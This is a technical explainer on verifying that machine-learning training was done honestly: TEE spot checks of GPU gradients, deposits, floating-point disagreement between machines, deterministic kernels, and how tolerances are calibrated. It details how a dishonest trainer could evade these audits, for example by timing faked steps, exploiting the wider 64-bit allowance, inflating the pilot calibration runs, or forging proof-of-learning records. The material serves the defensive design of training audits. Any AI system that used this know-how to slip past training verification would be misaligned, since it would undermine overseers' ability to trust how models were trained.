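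On ImageNet, accuracy depended on how tight the clip was. Without a clip, training was unstable and the model reached an accuracy of only 0.01. With looser clips it reached about 0.72, close to the reported state of the art of 0.73 for this network. The clip of 0.0005 slowed the attacker most, but it also lowered an honest client's accuracy to about 0.61, roughly 11 percentage points below the looser clips. These runs were much shorter than usual for ImageNet, and longer training might have closed some of the gap. An auditor who wants to keep the accuracy has to use a looser clip and check more often.

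DP-SGD avoids part of this dilemma because its privacy rules already require clipping and set $C$. Ge and colleagues therefore limit each false step without losing any more accuracy.

### Checking some phases more often

If some phases of training are more useful to an attacker than others, the TEE can check them more often and save checks elsewhere. Ge and colleagues give each step its own audit rate $p_t$ and require the rates to add up to $pT$, so that the expected number of checks stays the same. For a set $F$ of false steps, the detection probability becomes

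$$P_{\text{det}}(F) = 1 - \prod_{t \in F}(1-p_t)$$

Suppose the TEE checks the first 200 steps of a 1,000-step run at a rate of 0.3 and the other 800 at a rate of 0.05, which averages 100 checks in total. A trainer who fakes ten of the early steps is caught with a probability of 97 percent, and one who fakes ten of the later steps is caught with a probability of 40 percent. Under a uniform rate of 0.1, the probability would be 65 percent in both cases.

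Because the schedule is public, the trainer will cheat where the reward is high relative to the risk. An auditor who knew the value $v_t$ of a false step at each point $t$ could remove this advantage by checking step $t$ with probability $p_t = 1 - e^{-\lambda v_t}$, where the constant $\lambda$ is chosen to fit the budget. An attack with total value $V$ would then fail with probability $1 - e^{-\lambda V}$, wherever the trainer placed its false steps.

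In practice, the auditor has to guess the values, which depend on the attack. In Ge and colleagues' language-model runs, a false gradient shifted the final model most when it came 10 to 20 percent of the way through training. The backdoors in the GINN experiments often worked best at a different time. A checking schedule designed against one of these attacks could make the other easier. Ge and colleagues present uneven checking rates as an extension and prove the formula only for false steps fixed in advance. All their experiments use a uniform rate.

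### Deposits

An audit can also deter a trainer it would probably not catch, provided that the penalty is large enough. Say that cheating is worth $V$ to the trainer if it succeeds and costs it a deposit $d$ if the audit catches it. On average, cheating doesn't pay when

$$d \ge V\,\frac{1-P_{\text{det}}}{P_{\text{det}}}$$

For a single false step at an audit rate of 0.02, the deposit has to be 49 times the value of cheating. At a rate of 0.1, nine times that value is enough. If the trainer needs 50 false steps, a deposit of about 0.57 times the value is enough even at a rate of 0.02.

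Zhang and Muhr built a scheme of this kind in *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems* (2021). In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a central server. Ge and colleagues name TrustFL (2020) as an earlier federated learning system in which a TEE repeats a sample of an untrusted GPU's work.

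Zhang and Muhr worry about participants who skip computations to save money. They divide the work on each layer of the network into stages, each with $n$ similar small calculations. A participant does all $n$ and sends its TEE a hash that commits it to the results. The TEE then picks $k$ of the calculations at random and repeats them. If one is wrong, the participant is expelled and the server takes its deposit, which a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) has held since the participant joined.

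Even a single test comes close to making this work. If $m$ of the $n$ results are fake, one random test finds a fake with probability $m/n$, so the participant loses $d\,m/n$ on average. With $c$ as the cost of the whole stage, faking $m$ results saves $c\,m/n$. A deposit equal to $c$ would exactly cancel the savings, and a second test turns faking into a loss. The theorem that Zhang and Muhr prove asks for a somewhat larger deposit, because their proof uses a more cautious estimate of the detection probability. Honesty is the best policy for a participant who cares only about profit if the TEE makes at least two tests and

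$$d \ge \frac{c}{1 - e^{-(k-1)}}$$

For $k = 2$, the deposit is about 1.6 times the cost of the stage. Suppose a stage has 1,000 calculations and costs one dollar, and the deposit is two dollars. A participant who fakes half the results saves 50 cents, but the two tests have a 75 percent chance of finding a fake, so the average loss is $1.50. Faking a single result saves a tenth of a cent, and the tests would find it only two times in a thousand, but the average loss is still four times the saving.

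Running so few tests takes little time. In one experiment on a large image layer, the TEE spent 0.36 milliseconds on its tests during the forward pass, compared with 77 milliseconds to compute the whole layer itself. The participant had to hash all its results, which raised its time for the same layer from 74 to 85 milliseconds in the forward pass and from 112 to 173 milliseconds in the backward pass.

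The deposit can be this small only because a participant who skips a stage saves no more than the cost of computing it. A company that leaves out privacy noise gets a better model, which may be worth far more than the computing time, and an attacker who plants a backdoor may put almost any value on success. In these cases, the server would have to base the deposit on a value $V$ that it does not know.

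With a large deposit, an honest participant also loses more money if wrongly accused. Zhang and Muhr's TEE accepts a result only if it exactly matches the TEE's own. An honest participant whose GPU rounded the last digit differently would fail the test and lose its deposit.

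## Why do honest machines disagree, and can the disagreement be removed?

Honest machines get different digits because computers round after almost every operation, and different machines round at different points.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store gradients as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. The common 32-bit format, FP32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. If a result needs more digits, the machine rounds it to the nearest number it can store.

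Suppose two machines each keep three significant digits and have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. The first works from left to right. It rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4, so its total is 100. The second adds the two small numbers first and gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Both machines rounded every step correctly. Their totals differ because floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$.

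*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example that adds 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. In FP32, two orders of addition give sums about 0.000002 apart. One sum lies at the midpoint between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, and the other lies just above it. Rounding to 16 bits turns the first into 23.375 and the second into 23.390625, which makes the gap about 8,000 times as wide.

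### What differs between a GPU and a TEE

A training step contains millions of long sums, and a GPU splits each one among many parallel threads. According to Srivastava and colleagues, GPUs with different numbers of cores split the work differently, and differences in memory speed also change the order of addition. A TEE on an ordinary processor has far fewer threads and splits the sums in yet another way.

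The two machines also run different kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations such as a matrix multiplication. In Ge and colleagues' system, the GPU uses its manufacturer's library and the TEE uses one written for ordinary processors. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the kernel can vary even on one machine, because training software often times several kernels as it runs and picks the fastest.

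Some kernels fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. If the three-digit machine computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 and rounds the product first, it gets 1.02 − 1.02 = 0. A fused operation keeps the full product, 1.0201, and returns 0.0001.

The number format determines how large all these errors are. Rhyner and colleagues spread a language model over four GPUs instead of two and counted how many of its predicted tokens (words or pieces of words) changed. With the 4-bit format MXFP4, 18 times as many changed as with the 16-bit format BF16.

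Random numbers can also differ between machines, even from the same seed. Srivastava and colleagues generated random values on five types of GPU using PyTorch, a standard training library. All five produced identical lists of up to 40,960 values, but at 40,961 an older GPU began to give different ones. They fixed this by generating long lists in shorter pieces. Ge and colleagues' protocol needs similar care, because the GPU and the TEE each generate the privacy noise from a shared seed, and a large model needs millions of values.

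### Repeatable differences

Most of this variation is not random, although engineers call all of it "nondeterminism". Real randomness arises when threads add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the same program gives different digits on the same machine. Kernels that fix the order avoid this.

Once the order is fixed, a given setup nearly always repeats its results exactly, and the remaining differences are between setups. With the same software, seed and settings, Srivastava and colleagues got identical models from repeated runs on one type of GPU and different models from different types. These differences are regular enough to identify the setup. For example, a verifier can detect a swapped attention algorithm in a language model even when using another type of GPU. It can't detect a change in summation order this way, because the difference between the GPUs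 masks the effect.

The discrepancy between honest machines is mostly a stable property of the particular GPU and TEE. Ge and colleagues recomputed recorded steps both inside the TEE and on an unprotected machine, and the discrepancies matched to the last bit. An auditor can therefore measure the discrepancy in advance, but must measure it again if the trainer switches to another GPU family. The auditor can't simply predict the GPU's digits and subtract the difference, because the TEE would have to reproduce the GPU's kernels operation by operation.

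Small rounding differences can also grow. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on a 7-billion-parameter language model, where changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU generation shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points. A spot check avoids most of this growth because the TEE starts each recomputation from the current parameters, so only one step's rounding differences can build up.

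### The usual discrepancy and the rare large one

Ge and colleagues measured the discrepancy on honest runs as a normalized deviation, in units of the clipping norm $C$. It was tiny on the great majority of steps. Their calibration figures imply an average of at most about 0.00003 for the RoBERTa tasks. The average was higher for GPT-2, up to about 0.0008 on the worst task.

On rare steps, the discrepancy was at least about ten times its usual size. In one fully recorded RoBERTa run, it exceeded 0.0016 on 22 of about 14,000 steps. The largest discrepancy on any RoBERTa run, measured against a more precise 64-bit reference, was 0.0078. The CIFAR-10 runs had no such outliers.

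The tail, where honest machines disagree unusually widely, makes it hard for an auditor to choose a tolerance. One that fits only the ordinary steps would reject honest runs, and one wide enough for the tail would let a dishonest trainer deviate further on every step.

### Does clipping cause the tail?

Ge and colleagues attribute the tail to clipping. The rare steps typically contain an example whose gradient length is almost exactly $C$. The researchers argue that a rounding difference in the measured length can then make the machines shrink the gradient by visibly different amounts.

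The geometry of clipping makes this unlikely. Clipping moves a gradient that is too long to the nearest point of a ball with radius $C$ and leaves all others where they are. Mathematicians call this a projection, and Ge and colleagues use that description themselves when they construct their attacks. Projection onto a ball never increases the distance between two vectors:

$$\lVert \text{clip}(u) - \text{clip}(v) \rVert \le \lVert u - v \rVert$$

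With $C = 1$, suppose the GPU computes a gradient of length 1.000001 and the TEE computes one of length 0.999999 in the same direction. The GPU shrinks its gradient to length 1, and the TEE leaves its own unchanged. Clipping therefore reduces the difference from 0.000002 to 0.000001, with no jump at the boundary. Averaging does not add to the discrepancy either, since the difference between two averages is never longer than the average of the individual differences.

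So if each machine clips its gradient correctly, any large discrepancy must come from the raw gradients. The exception is a program that calculates the length separately from the gradient, for example to save memory, and then shrinks the gradient by a slightly wrong factor. But a rounding error in the length is too small to explain the tail. In a batch of 256, one example contributes at most $C/256$ to the average. To cause a discrepancy of $0.0003C$, ten times the usual size for RoBERTa, the two machines' values for that example's length would have to differ by about 8 percent.

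The largest RoBERTa discrepancy also suggests that the disagreement starts in the raw gradients. One example in a batch of 256 can change the average gradient by at most $2C/256$, or $0.0078C$. It reaches that limit only if the two machines' clipped gradients for it have full length and opposite directions. The two largest discrepancies that Ge and colleagues observed were close to this value. This suggests that a single example's gradient was reversed, although several smaller differences could add up to the same figure by chance. If one gradient was reversed, the two machines' raw gradients for that example were at least $2C$ apart before clipping.

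Examples near the boundary may appear in these steps only because longer gradients carry more weight in the average. If the raw gradients are the cause, computing them more precisely might remove the tail, but a more careful clipping routine would not.

### Recording the close calls

An auditor can try to eliminate the discrepancy instead of tolerating it. With exact agreement, even the smallest tampering on a checked step would show, and the two sides could compare short hashes instead of whole models. Srivastava and colleagues point out that attackers have forged evidence in earlier schemes that compared saved parameters within a tolerance.

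In their own method, a trainer and an outside auditor train the same model on different GPUs and get identical parameters. The auditor has enough hardware to repeat the run, and a judge, who can afford to repeat only a small part of it, settles disputes. It works as follows:

1. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision, although the client wants a 32-bit model. Rounding errors then affect only the last digits of the longer format.
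2. After each layer of the network, in both the forward and the backward pass, the trainer rounds the results to 32 bits. This removes most of the differences between machines.
3. The trainer writes a log of its rounding decisions, recording "up" or "down" for values that are far enough from the nearest 32-bit number, and "ignore" for the rest.
4. The auditor repeats the training and rounds in the same way. If its own rounding went in the opposite direction to the log, it adopts the trainer's choice.
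5. Both sides regularly hash their parameters and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, a structure in which one final hash depends on all the others. If the final hashes match, the audit is over.
6. If they differ, the two sides search for the first checkpoint at which they disagree, halving the range each time. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. The judge then needs to examine only the training between that checkpoint and the one before.

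The log is necessary because two nearly equal values can lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The same thing happens when rounding to whole numbers:

| Trainer's value | Auditor's value | Each rounds to | Log entry | Auditor ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4999 | 2.5001 | 2 and 3 | down | 2 |
| 2.0001 | 1.9999 | 2 and 2 | ignore | 2 |

In the second row the machines already agree. If the trainer had logged "down" there, the auditor would have rounded 1.9999 down to 1 and created a difference. The trainer therefore needs a threshold for when to log "ignore", and the researchers set it by measuring how far apart the results from different GPUs are for each type of layer. The threshold still has to fit the hardware, but a bad choice makes honest parties' results differ and does not widen what a dishonest trainer can submit.

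Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on Shakespeare. Every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) produced identical models. When they used rounding without the log, the models still diverged.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
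| Ordinary step | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's step | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's step | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |

The "ordinary" times exclude only rounding and writing to disk, so they may already include the extra time for 64-bit arithmetic, which the researchers list as a separate drawback. The logs are the bigger problem. At these sizes, one pass over the Shakespeare text produces about 43 gigabytes of logs, and 100 passes over CIFAR-10 produce about 7.5 terabytes.

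Almost all of this logging is unnecessary. In a ResNet-50 step, the auditor made about 25 corrections among more than 400 million logged values. When the researchers rounded more coarsely, by dropping the last five bits of each 32-bit value, the auditor had nothing to correct in the runs they tried. Other runs could still need corrections, because a value could always fall close to a rounding boundary.

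A dishonest trainer could also put false entries in the log. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would give the trainer little power, since it could only choose between neighbouring numbers in a few close cases and would otherwise have to train as agreed. They found a parameter distance of about 1.1 between final models trained on different GPUs, compared with 133 between models that had seen the data in a different order. But their correction rule, as defined, does not test whether the auditor's own value is near a boundary. A cautious auditor would add this test, because without it a trainer could lie about far more than the close cases.

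### Fixing the order

Another way to remove disagreement caused by the order of operations is to make every machine use the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a library called RepOps. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic defines the result of each addition or multiplication, so machines that follow it and perform the same operations in the same order get the same bits, without a log or extra precision.

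Their system is for a client who hires two or more providers to run the same training and wants the right result if at least one is honest. If the providers' results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. The providers first send hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints. They then rerun the segment where their hashes first differ, with 20 more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single step. With 20 checkpoints per round, each provider reruns less than 6 percent of the training.

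The search then continues inside that step. The providers send hashes for every operator in the network, such as one matrix multiplication, together with its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operator where the providers agree on the inputs but not the output, and recomputes only that operator. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

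The search depends on honest providers getting exactly the same results. If two of them rounded differently, their results would differ from the first few operators, and the referee would wrongly convict one of them.

RepOps slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30 percent on various GPUs. On an A100, it slowed both training and running a Llama model with a billion parameters by about 60 percent. The client also has to pay for at least two complete training runs. In return, the referee can catch a single false operation anywhere in the run, which random spot checks would probably miss.

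Other engineers have fixed the order for different reasons, mainly to make bugs reproducible and to keep training consistent with the software that serves the model. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published kernels whose output does not depend on what else is in the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these kernels initially reduced throughput by about 61.5 percent, and the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, cut that loss to about 34 percent. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) extends the idea to models split across several GPUs, so that the result does not depend on the number of GPUs. Developers of the largest models have begun to use such methods too. The training software for DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in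 GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*.

Most of these kernels make results identical across repeated runs on one machine or across machines of the same type, which is easier than making a GPU's results match those of a different processor. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical outputs on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, but only for the linear layers of an already trained model.

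Fixing the order of operations may not be enough to make GPUs from different manufacturers agree. Rhyner and colleagues explain that these GPUs round the intermediate results of low-precision matrix multiplications differently, so the same order can still give different bits. By their figures, OPEN-1B, an earlier system that can replay training on different hardware, takes 5.2 to 6.8 times the normal running time.

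### Sums that need no rounding

The order in which a machine adds numbers affects the result only if it rounds along the way. Rhyner and colleagues use this fact in CertiSum, a system that makes training identical on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. CertiSum works with MXFP4, a format in which each number is one of a few small values (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign) multiplied by a power of two that it shares with neighbouring numbers.

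Measured in a small enough common unit, all these numbers are integers, and so are their products. GPUs typically add the products in FP32, which can hold every integer up to $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million, exactly. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ denote the integers to be multiplied, then no partial sum needs rounding in any order, provided that

$$\sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24}$$

and the exponents stay within FP32's range. If all the numbers share the same power of two, the largest possible product is 12 × 12 = 144, so more than 100,000 such products fit. Very different powers of two make the integers larger and leave less room.

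Checking the condition directly would take as long as the multiplication. CertiSum instead collects a few statistics about each row of numbers while converting the row to 4 bits, and uses these statistics to calculate an upper limit for the sum. If the limit is low enough, the GPU's ordinary result is exact. Otherwise, CertiSum recomputes the result with a slower exact method. It uses the slower method from the start for operations that rarely pass the test. In tests on web text, 99.2 percent of the matrix results needed no more than 24 binary digits.

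Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and got bit-identical parameters, gradients and optimizer state. On three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, exact training steps were 12 to 61 percent slower than ordinary MXFP4 steps with larger inputs, and up to 77 percent slower with smaller ones. With the larger inputs, exact training was still faster than their 16-bit training.

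### When an audit still needs a tolerance

Exact agreement is easiest if the verifier uses the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer. Fixed settings and kernels that perform operations in a fixed order are then often enough. The replays proposed for international AI agreements could work this way. If the GPUs differ, the trainer can keep a rounding log or use kernels like those of Verde and CertiSum, though this slows training.

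A TEE on an ordinary processor is a harder case. In principle, it could follow the same order of operations as the GPU, since both can do standard FP32 arithmetic. But the trainer would have to avoid the GPU's fastest matrix hardware, whose rounding may not follow the standard, and both sides would need the same code for functions such as exponentials. Exact sums would suit a TEE better because they don't depend on the hardware, but Srivastava, Arun, Rhyner and their colleagues compared GPUs only with other GPUs.

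TrustFL+, by Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), deals with floating-point differences between a GPU and a TEE in federated learning. In its predecessor, TrustFL, participants commit to their GPU's results through a Merkle tree. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) reports that TrustFL is 10 to 100 times as fast as training entirely in a TEE. Such commitments make rounding a serious problem because two results that differ only in the last digit have completely different hashes, so the TEE cannot use the hashes to check whether an honest participant's result was close to its own.

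A tolerance also adds nothing to the GPU's work and lets the trainer keep its existing kernels. Exactness slows every step, including the nine in ten that nobody checks at an audit rate of 0.1. A slowdown of 60 percent, as with RepOps on Llama, would be several times the overhead of the whole audit in Ge and colleagues' language-model runs, which is under 15 percent at that rate.

Exactness may be worth the drawbacks for an audit that must catch a single false operation. But Ge and colleagues conclude that, on the older GPUs and ordinary processors they consider, a verifier that required identical bits would abort every honest run.

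## Where should the tolerance be set?

Because of the tail of rare, large discrepancies, any single tolerance is either too tight for honest runs or too loose for dishonest ones.

Suppose one honest step in 1,000 exceeds the tolerance. At an audit rate of 0.1, any given step then has a one in 10,000 chance of ending the run. That sounds negligible, but RoBERTa takes 14,210 steps on the duplicate-question task. The probability of a false abort, meaning the rejection of an honest run, is

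$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.001)^{14210} \approx 0.76$$

In the RoBERTa run that Ge and colleagues recorded in full, 22 steps exceeded 0.0016. With 0.0016 as the only tolerance, this honest run would have failed with probability $1 - 0.9^{22}$, or about 90 percent.

One honest step above the tolerance creates a 10 percent risk of a false abort. Ge and colleagues want false aborts in at most one run in 1,000. With a single tolerance, such a step could occur at most once in about 100 runs, or 1.4 million steps, so the tolerance would have to exceed almost every deviation that honest machines produce.

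For RoBERTa, the tolerance must be at least 0.0078, the largest observed discrepancy. This is about 260 times the average discrepancy, and a dishonest trainer could use the full tolerance on every step. If the deviations all pointed in the same direction, they would add up to 111 times the clipping norm over 14,210 steps.

### Two limits instead of one

Ge and colleagues therefore use two limits and treat the steps between them separately. When the TEE checks a step, it recomputes the aggregate gradient in 32-bit precision and measures how far the GPU's submission is from the result, in units of the clipping norm. It then proceeds as follows:

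1. If the distance is at most $\tau_{\text{abs}}$, the TEE accepts the step and adds the distance to a ledger. The run ends if the ledger passes its limit.
2. If the distance is larger, the TEE recomputes the gradient in 64-bit precision and measures the submission's distance from this more accurate result. Up to $\rho_{\text{amb}}$, it accepts the step and adds one to a counter. The run ends if the counter passes its limit.
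3. If the distance from the 64-bit result exceeds $\rho_{\text{amb}}$, the run ends at once.

| | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit $\tau_{\text{abs}}$ | 0.0016 | 0.00174 | 0.00073 |
| Upper limit $\rho_{\text{amb}}$ | 0.01185 | 0.00489 | 0.00146 |
| Ledger limit | 0.088 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Counter limit | 25 | 17 | 5 |

These values apply at an audit rate of 0.1. The rule for CIFAR-10 is simpler because its honest runs showed no tail. The TEE compares the same 32-bit distance with an upper limit set at twice the lower one, without any 64-bit computation, and still adds steps between the two limits to the counter.

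The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits instead of 24, so the TEE's own rounding error almost disappears. The GPU's submission will be close to the new reference if that error caused the large discrepancy, but the gap will remain if the GPU caused it. The 64-bit reference can therefore resolve only the difficult honest cases caused by the TEE's rounding error, although Ge and colleagues say that it resolves the difficult honest cases in general. They measured the discrepancy of 0.0078 against a 64-bit reference, so the honest GPU was that far off on that step. The wider limit has to cover such cases, and for RoBERTa it is more than seven times the lower one.

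Reversing one example's gradient changes the average by at most $2C/B$, so the upper limit can also be expressed as a number of reversals. The RoBERTa limit equals about 1.5 reversals in a batch of 256, which leaves room for the one reversed gradient that the largest discrepancies suggest. The GPT-2 limit equals 0.16 of a reversal in a batch of 64, or 0.08 in a batch of 32. One fully reversed gradient in an honest GPT-2 run would cause a discrepancy of at least 0.031, six times the limit, and checking that step would end the run. No such reversal occurred in the GPT-2 pilot runs, where the largest 64-bit discrepancy was 0.00066.

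### Plausible is not the same as honest

Suppose a dishonest trainer takes an ordinary RoBERTa step and shifts the gradient by 0.01 in a useful direction. The 32-bit comparison shows a distance of about 0.01, which is above the lower limit, so the TEE repeats the step in 64-bit precision. The distance is still about 0.01, which is below 0.01185, so the TEE accepts the step.

An honest GPU could have deviated this much on a difficult step. This step was not difficult, but the TEE does not test for difficulty. Ge and colleagues write that passing the 64-bit check "certifies plausibility, not honesty". The trainer can trigger this second check on purpose to be allowed a larger deviation than under the first.

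The TEE therefore counts these acceptances. In the fully recorded RoBERTa run, 22 steps exceeded the lower limit, and at an audit rate of 0.1 the TEE would check about two of them. A trainer who used the wider allowance on hundreds of steps would soon exceed the 25 acceptances allowed. The ledger similarly constrains trainers who stay just below the lower limit.

### Calibration on honest runs

Nobody can derive these limits from the hardware's specifications, so Ge and colleagues measured honest runs. They began with 32 runs on one GPU–TEE pair to learn the shape of the body and the tail and work out rules for setting the limits. These runs probably varied less than runs would in practice, because the four runs of each configuration used the same data order and differed only in their noise.

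They then made eight pilot runs on the GPU–TEE pair they planned to use, one for each combination of language model and task. They recorded the 64-bit discrepancy on every step and the 32-bit discrepancy on every tenth. They used these results to choose one set of limits for all RoBERTa models and another for all GPT-2 models, then froze both. No pilot step exceeded the upper limit.

Bad calibration mainly hurts honest trainers. The bound on hidden deviation, covered in the next section, depends only on the frozen limits and the secret coins, so it holds even if the limits fit honest runs badly. But wider limits weaken the bound, which gives the trainer a reason to want them. If it ran the pilots unsupervised, it could deliberately add deviations to widen the limits. The auditor should therefore run the pilots itself, on the same type of hardware.

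### The false-abort formula

Take an honest run in which every discrepancy is already fixed, so that only the TEE's coins are random. Let $Z$ be the sum of the small discrepancies on checked steps, $M$ the number of steps that the TEE would accept only after the 64-bit check, and $H$ the number beyond the upper limit. The probability of a false abort is

$$q_{\text{FA}} = 1 - \Pr[Z \le K_{\text{sub}}] \cdot \Pr[\text{Bin}(M,p) \le K_{\text{amb}}] \cdot (1-p)^H$$

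Here $K_{\text{sub}}$ is the ledger limit, $K_{\text{amb}}$ is the counter limit, and $\text{Bin}(M,p)$ is the number of those $M$ steps that the coins select. An honest run passes only if the ledger stays within its limit, the counter does too, and no coin selects a step beyond the upper limit. The three probabilities multiply because they concern different steps, and each step has its own coin.

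In the fully recorded run, $H$ is 0 and $M$ is 22. The counter cannot pass 25 even if the TEE checks all 22 steps, so only the ledger could cause a false abort. Ge and colleagues calculate that the probability of this is at most $4 \times 10^{-100}$. With a single tolerance of 0.0016, the same run would have had a 90% chance of failing.

This number describes one run and accounts only for the randomness of the coin flips. A different honest run could have larger discrepancies. To confirm a false-abort rate of at most one in 1,000 by counting failures alone, an auditor would need about 3,000 honest runs without a false abort. This follows from the rule of three: if an event never occurs in $n$ independent trials, its probability is at most about $3/n$, with 95 percent confidence.

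### How good is the evidence?

Most of the evidence comes from Ge and colleagues' calibration runs. They calculated an upper estimate of the false-abort probability for each run, then repeated the calculation with all the honest statistics raised by 20 percent.

| | Calibration runs | False-abort estimate | With statistics 20% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 3 | 0.0000000028 | 0.0000013 |
| GPT-2 | 4 | 0.0000087 | 0.0004 to 0.001 |
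| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.00011 | 0.00029 |

All the estimates meet the target of 0.001, but this was likely because the checks were in-sample, using the same seven language-model runs that helped to set the limits. The estimates for these runs also assume that the recorded tenth of the steps is representative of the rest. For CIFAR-10, the researchers had data only from randomly checked steps and used the rule of three to put an upper bound on how often an honest step might exceed the lower limit.

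The table leaves out the eighth language-model run, RoBERTa-large on duplicate questions, because its estimate was about 0.2. The estimate was that high because nine-tenths of the 32-bit discrepancies were missing and the calculation had to allow for large values among them, so it does not mean that one in five such runs would fail. To settle the question, Ge and colleagues announced a new run of the same configuration in advance, gave it a fresh seed and recorded every step. This is the run with 22 large discrepancies and an estimate of $4 \times 10^{-100}$. It is also the only held-out run, meaning one that played no part in setting the limits, so there is none for GPT-2 or CIFAR-10.

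GPT-2 most needs a safety margin. On its worst task, the lower limit is only about twice the average honest discrepancy, and honest checks use an estimated 73 percent of the ledger's limit, compared with at most 43 percent for RoBERTa. If the honest statistics rise by 30 percent, the average charge reaches 95 percent of the ledger's limit. Chance differences in which steps the TEE checks then push too many honest runs over that limit, and GPT-2 misses the false-alarm target.

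A rise of this size is quite possible. Ge and colleagues compared the calibration data with 3,770 checks from their later timing runs, which used different software versions on the GPU. On six of the eight tasks, the average discrepancy was between 0.81 and 1.23 times its calibrated value, and on the other two it was lower. They consider this within their 20 percent test, but 1.23 is slightly outside it. If that figure belongs to the GPT-2 task with the thinnest margin, a full-length run could miss the target.

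The tail in these checks was as expected. Only one check exceeded the lower limit, and its 64-bit discrepancy was about 0.91 of a reversed example, well within the upper limit for RoBERTa.

### When the limits stop being valid

A new family of GPU, or a change to the software or hardware that computes the trusted reference, requires a full recalibration. If only the training software on the GPU changes, Ge and colleagues first compare the discrepancies from new honest runs with the calibrated range, and recalibrate if the discrepancies fall outside it.

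Such measurements apply only to the setup that produced them. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), which sets a threshold for detecting errors in matrix multiplications, reports that all 44 tests on one NVIDIA T4 GPU gave identical bits on repeated runs. The paper limits this finding to that combination of GPU model, driver, CUDA version and PyTorch build.

Changing how the TEE groups examples may have little effect on the discrepancy. When Ge and colleagues divided one recorded language-model step into groups of 256, 8 or 4 examples, the discrepancy was identical to the last bit. For one CIFAR-10 step, regrouping changed it by at most one part in ten million. This suggests that an auditor can spread a check over more or fewer processors without recalibrating, though a single step in each case is little evidence.

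The length of the run matters too, because the ledger and counter limits are fixed totals and honest discrepancies keep adding to the ledger during training. On the worst GPT-2 task, honest discrepancies alone would on average fill the ledger in a run 37 percent longer than the calibrated one. A higher audit rate also fills the ledger faster. At a rate of 0.15 instead of 0.1, the TEE checks 50 percent more steps, and the expected honest charge on that task rises to about 110 percent of the limit. The auditor would have to raise the limit, which changes how much deviation a trainer can hide.

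If the TEE permanently records failures, as Ge and colleagues propose, a false abort has worse consequences than having to repeat a run. An honest company whose limits were out of date could lose the right to certify later runs from that TEE instance.

### The threshold in proof-of-learning

An older scheme, *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), left much more room between honest error and rejection. It was meant to let trainers prove that they had done the work of training a model. The trainer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals. A verifier, who doesn't need a TEE, picks the intervals with the largest changes, repeats the training for each one and accepts the result if it is within a distance $\delta$ of the trainer's.

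They proposed that $\delta$ should satisfy

$$\max_t \varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t)$ is the error when an honest verifier repeats the training from saved point $t$ to the next. The upper end, $d_{\text{ref}}$, is the distance between two models that different parties trained independently, with different starting parameters and data orders. Two models that far apart should not count as related.

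In the experiments, the honest error for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 was about 0.001 of $d_{\text{ref}}$ when the verifier repeated one step at a time, so the rule allows thresholds that differ by a factor of about 1,000. A threshold near the top of this range would let a trainer move almost the whole way to an unrelated model between two saved points.

Longer intervals raise the lower end of the range of usable tolerances because rounding differences build up. When the verifier repeated all 200 passes over the data from the start, the error reached 0.96 of $d_{\text{ref}}$, so an honest repetition ended up almost as far from the original model as an unrelated model would be. Deterministic software settings reduced the error to 0.57 of $d_{\text{ref}}$ but slowed training. Jia and colleagues concluded that verification has to be done in short segments.

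Other researchers later showed how to forge proofs that pass, beginning with *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) says that an adversary may exploit a loose threshold. Ge and colleagues avoid the wide range by setting their limits just above the honest error, but they need much better data on that error to do so.

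### Worst-case bounds and measured profiles

An auditor could also try to calculate the tolerance from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with measurement. Its system is for users who pay someone else to run a published model. Like Verde, TAO narrows a dispute down to one operator, but it accepts small differences in that operator's output. (The paper's earlier version, *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (2025), used the name NAO.)

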